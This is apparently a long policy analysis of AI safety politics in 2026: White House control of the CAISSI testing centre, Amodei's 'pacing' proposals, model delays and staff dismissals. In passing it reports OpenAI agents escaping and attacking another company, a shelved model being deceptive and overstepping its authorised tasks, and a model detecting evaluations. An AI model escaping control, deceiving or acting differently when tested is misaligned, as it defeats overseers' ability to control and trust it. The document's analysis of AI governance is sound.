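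Reuters' earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), published on 12 October, relayed a story from The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official. The two accounts differ on whether the arrangement was a formal move or an informal request, but they draw on different sources and agree that the White House was taking closer control. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

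Other facts about CAISSI don't depend on an anonymous source. In April its director lost the job within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics feared the White House would soften or hide findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the end of publication makes the first more worrying. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss could play down fallout partly because his commission controlled much of the evidence. If CAISSI found a serious danger in a new model and the White House preferred to keep quiet, the public might learn of it only if the company disclosed it.

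### After Wiles

Three days after Republicans lost Congress, Trump announced that Stephen Miller, a deputy best known for immigration policy, would replace Wiles as chief of staff on 9 November. *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (Whisnant, 2026) reports that Wiles moved to Trump's political operation. There is no sign that AI influenced the decision, but Wiles had been coordinating the government's AI work, and The Information said her departure left a "void" on AI and cyber policy.

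Cairncross left less than two weeks later. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a White House official confirmed his departure. Miller had reportedly pushed for it, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. If the October plan for CAISSI had gone ahead, its three officials lost one of the two people they were supposed to report to.

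For a few days it was unclear who had replaced him. Matishak identified Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) then reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that Clayton would do the job until the Senate confirmed Davies. Clayton was therefore running the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the White House cyber office just as AI-assisted attacks were increasing. Sabin (2026) called the situation a leadership vacuum in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*. Putting all three under one person might reduce the old rivalries, but it makes AI policy depend on how much time he has for it.

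### Is Trump another Reagan?

Minutes and summit transcripts show that Ronald Reagan privately wanted something better than his administration's policy. Some advocates might hope the same is true of Trump, but the only evidence is press reports of divided advisers. Where those reports mention his own attitude, it matches what he says in public. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), for instance, describes him as untroubled by warnings of extinction, though it is a second-hand summary and adds little.

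Trump may still have private doubts. Most of the papers on Reagan stayed closed for years, and similar evidence about a sitting president would be unusual. But Reagan also stated his goal in public, and Trump has said nothing similar.

His government's actions have been more cautious than his words. It forced two models off the market, agreed to a channel with China and, according to the White House, asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks. Two explanations could account for this without a hidden conviction on his part. His officials may have done these things and he let them, or he may take hacking and Chinese competition seriously and dismiss only the idea that machines could escape human control. The second explanation fits his remark about robots and the June ban, which was about cybersecurity.

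Trump's position looks more like the reverse of Jimmy Carter's. Carter wanted a test ban and his officials wore him down, while some of Trump's officials wanted safeguards and Trump would not support them in public. In 1986, George Shultz could tell reluctant colleagues that Reagan disagreed with them about abolition. On AI safety, the opponents of Wiles and Bessent were the ones who could cite the president's view.

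A president can give way to a movement he doesn't sympathize with. George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 testing moratorium because he would have lost something he wanted by refusing. Advocates should probably expect Trump to behave like Bush, and look for a potential loss or gain that matters to him rather than wait for him to reveal a different opinion.

### What advisers can deliver

Advisers in this position do best when a safeguard also serves one of the president's own aims. The export controls addressed a fear of cyberattacks, and the channel with China accompanied a summit that Trump wanted to succeed. Advisers can also prepare plans in advance, since a government in a hurry tends to use whatever plan is ready. If a serious AI accident changed Trump's mind, his staff would already have a framework for reviewing models.

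Sympathetic advisers cannot commit Trump to a policy. In September he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. An adviser can't make such a request binding, promise that the president will sign a bill or keep a process going after losing the job. Velikhov once presented Gorbachev with seismologists who had already arrived, but he was working for a leader who wanted a test ban. An official who tried the same with Trump would risk losing both the policy and the job.

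Private support from officials may also tempt advocates to stay quiet, for fear of embarrassing people who are helping them. Some discretion is sensible, since public praise from campaigners could have damaged Wiles. But if advocates stay quiet and the official then leaves, there may be nobody outside government who knows what it had agreed to do. Advocates can reduce that risk by pressing the government to publish the review framework and CAISSI's test results, which would help an ally's successor as much as the ally.

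Congress could go further and give the centre a permanent place in law, its own budget and a duty to publish. Trump might sign such a law more readily than one that limits AI companies, because it would not stop them from building anything. The British institute needs the same protection, although its budget has so far been safe without it.

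## Heads of AI companies who call for a slowdown

The heads of AI companies have more direct power over AI than any senator or White House adviser, because they can slow their own research without anyone else's vote or signature. In September 2026 several of them publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast. Over the next three months OpenAI shelved one model and Anthropic delayed another, while OpenAI and Google released new ones.

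### From the July statement to 12 September

Employees asked for the means to slow down before their employers did. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier labs, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It said that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

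On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not accuse either company of faking it. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

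The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to adopt one of its proposals, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had agreed by that night, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

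Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing of the essay more than its content. The resignation is not one of the two reasons Amodei gives for changing his mind. His plan is also so detailed that it probably took more than four days to prepare, and the essay's title repeats the employees' phrase from July. But the resignation had made the subject front-page news, so rival companies would have found it awkward to say nothing.

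Competition for hires also gives companies a practical reason to care what their researchers think. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If hiring matters that much, employees have some of the influence over company heads that constituents had over the nuclear freeze's sponsors in Congress.

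### What Amodei proposed in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI's agents had escaped in July and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

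His word for this was pacing, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan had three parts:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier lab would give an outside team, such as the non-profit METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
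- Coordination among democracies: labs would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
- Global coordination: the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who have no power to slow a race they observe. Limits on the rate of progress depended on rivals agreeing to them and perhaps on the US government waiving antitrust law. A worldwide limit also depended on China.

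*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The legal risk is real, but Altman gave that claim some support when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei considered a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible international agreement. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because those caps seldom forced either side to change its plans much.

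China may also refuse the terms. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead and keep export controls, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib thinks the United States would have to threaten to slow China's progress to get a mutual agreement. But Amodei wrote that the three parts need not happen strictly in order, so a refusal by China would not excuse American companies from agreeing on limits among themselves.

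### The November sequel

On 30 November Amodei published Part 2, which outlined a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The government could also block the training or release of models that passed certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety.

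Amodei wanted this law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His position on state laws was stronger than that of the Senate negotiators, whose draft would have overridden those laws. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

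### What the companies had done by December

Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and that a White House accord recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Outside access has already produced one useful finding. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. But invited evaluators are in a weaker position than the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent, because a bank cannot lawfully remove its supervisors.

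OpenAI is the clearest case of a company holding back a product. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI also said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

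In mid-November, however, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Shelving the earlier model had delayed the company's next flagship by weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces and otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Its system card, the safety report published with a release, also recorded more signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better during it, which makes the good scores harder to trust.

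Google's releases did not slow. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Hassabis had not broken a promise, because he had endorsed a coordinated slowdown and no coordination had followed, but his endorsement had so far required Google to give up nothing.

In Part 2, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. He promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects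 such as alignment. It also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and agreed as an experiment to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

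Both men could be right. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival and still postpone a dangerous system, whoever builds it, by no more than a few days.

The waiting periods would do more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate their effect on the arrival of superintelligence. During a wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The estimates are these:

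| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Under way at Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | An experiment at Anthropic | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
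| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed for federal law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two stages of automation (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence, for a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |

Both sets of figures rest on the same model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so they are not independent. They also assume that companies would keep up the waits throughout. Even so, the largest estimate is about five months, well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

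These forecasts estimate when capabilities will arrive, so they leave out other benefits of a delay, such as better security if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal. Outsiders can't yet check how Anthropic used the time. In a discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could answer the question directly if Anthropic let them publish how it used its computers before and during the delay.

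### A dropped pledge and three dismissals

Anthropic once had a stronger commitment than any of these, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes the lost pledge as a promise to halt development of Anthropic's models if the company failed to control their risks. In Part 2, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong reasons to remain optimistic. Under the old pledge, critics could have pointed to a failure to control the risks, which would have required a halt.

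The November delay resembles what the old pledge would have required, since Anthropic decided that its safety standards were too low for the next model and waited. But Anthropic chose the standard itself and will decide in January whether it has met it.

OpenAI's treatment of its own staff raised a different doubt. On 9 October it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with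 METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody outside the company has enough evidence to settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to enforce strict rules on confidential information. But Altman had promised four weeks earlier to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Amodei had named METR as an example of such an evaluator. Employees need to know what they may tell such evaluators, or they will say very little. The dismissals may have made them more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

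### Reasons to treat company heads as allies

Company heads see unreleased models, internal accidents and the actual speed of research, which outsiders can only guess at. When Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, he told the public something that no campaigner could have established.

They also have credibility with politicians, because a warning about one's own product is hard to dismiss as ignorant. Senator Bernie Sanders relied on this credibility in September, when he argued for a ban on the grounds that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. The laboratory directors who advised Carter had similar authority and used it against a test ban. A senator who hears from technical experts that a limit is practical has one less reason to vote against it.

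AI company heads' direct control over the work may matter most. Like Gorbachev when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, Amodei could order a delay without waiting for his rivals. But Gorbachev gave up his moratorium when the United States did not join, and Anthropic's delay could also end in January if its rivals do not join.

### Reasons for caution

Anthropic has much to gain from appearing responsible, and perhaps from a slowdown too. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A limit that held every company to the same pace could keep the leader in front. Karpf is willing to suppose Amodei's concern is genuine, but concludes that one man should not have so much power over the outcome.

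Self-interest doesn't explain everything Amodei proposes, since a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to argue for stronger state laws and full liability. The measures Anthropic has taken do not seem to have frightened investors. It raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest share offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But a share price can move on a given day for many reasons, and the reaction to a delay doesn't show that investors would welcome Anthropic giving up a year's revenue if safety required it.

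Competition limits what even a sincere company head can do. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Each company's reason for continuing is that the others exist, so they could all publicly agree that they should slow down without any of them doing so.

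Campaigners also risk letting companies define what counts as safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. If politicians treat Amodei as the voice of AI safety, Congress may argue about whether companies should wait 14 days or 60, and a pause will look extreme. The Jackson-Warner resolution had a similar effect on the nuclear freeze in 1982 by offering senators a weaker measure with the same name. Amodei is more open than the resolution's sponsors were, since he uses a different word and says he rejects a pause.

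So far his essays have not reduced the pressure for stronger limits. Sanders and Casar released their bill eleven days after the first essay, and Senator Slotkin called for a pause within a week of the second. Supporters of stronger limits could still demobilise if Congress passed a mild law with the companies' support, especially advocates who depend on Anthropic's political spending.

### "Not a safe AI company"

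On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the pledge the company had dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

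The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They agreed that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved but not on what the company should do instead, so the statement was more useful as a warning to investors and politicians than as a demand on Anthropic.

In his second essay, published twelve days later, Amodei answers the main charge, though he may not have had the statement in mind. He says Anthropic is in a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are inadequate.

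Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with rough numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance when a rival does, then stopping alone would be a bad bet. The argument holds if Anthropic's presence has no effect on the others, but Amodei concedes that it has some. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, taking part raises the chance of success from 60 to about 67 percent. If its participation also speeds up the race enough to lower everyone's chances by 7 points, the benefit disappears.

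No one knows any of these numbers, but laying them out shows that the disagreement is about how much faster and more recklessly other companies work because Anthropic competes with them. The signers think the effect is large, and Amodei thinks Anthropic's good example outweighs it. Its rivals' responses offer some evidence for each side. Within a day, OpenAI promised to copy the embedded evaluators, but two months later it released a new flagship model.

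### Robert Oppenheimer and the Pentagon's designation

The nuclear figure most like these company heads is Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee unanimously recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the country should never produce the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil "in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too. President Truman decided in January 1950 to pursue the bomb.

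By 1953 Lewis Strauss, who had favoured the hydrogen bomb, was chairman of the commission. That December the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Officials cited, among other things, his past association with communists and his opposition to the bomb. After a hearing in which Edward Teller testified against him, a board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by 4 to 1 in June 1954. The majority said the reasons were his character and associations, not his advice, but many scientists did not believe this. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

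Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is similar in some ways. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

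In both cases the government used a security judgment against someone who had objected to a military project, and denied that the objection was the reason. Both cases could also discourage others from objecting. A rival company watching the dispute would have learned that refusing the Pentagon is expensive. But the designation had nothing to do with Amodei's call for a slowdown, which came later and concerned how fast companies develop AI, not how the military uses it.

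The comparison with Oppenheimer fails because the heads of AI companies have power he lacked. He advised a state that owned the laboratories, the materials and the bombs. Truman could overrule him, and after losing his clearance Oppenheimer could no longer see the secrets he needed to give advice. Anthropic owns its models, kept its researchers and most of its customers, and sold $81 billion of shares while the designation was in force. The government cannot remove such a company from the field by withdrawing a clearance, but it can still hurt it badly. In June its export controls took two leading models off the market, for 18 days by Rasser's (2026) count in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

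Oppenheimer also had no financial stake in his advice. He recommended that the country not build the hydrogen bomb, and he could not carry out that recommendation himself. Amodei could stop Anthropic's work, but he recommends continuing it more slowly, and his company profits if people accept that advice. Campaigners could take Oppenheimer's opposition largely at face value. For company heads, what their companies delay, publish and let outsiders inspect is better evidence than their statements.
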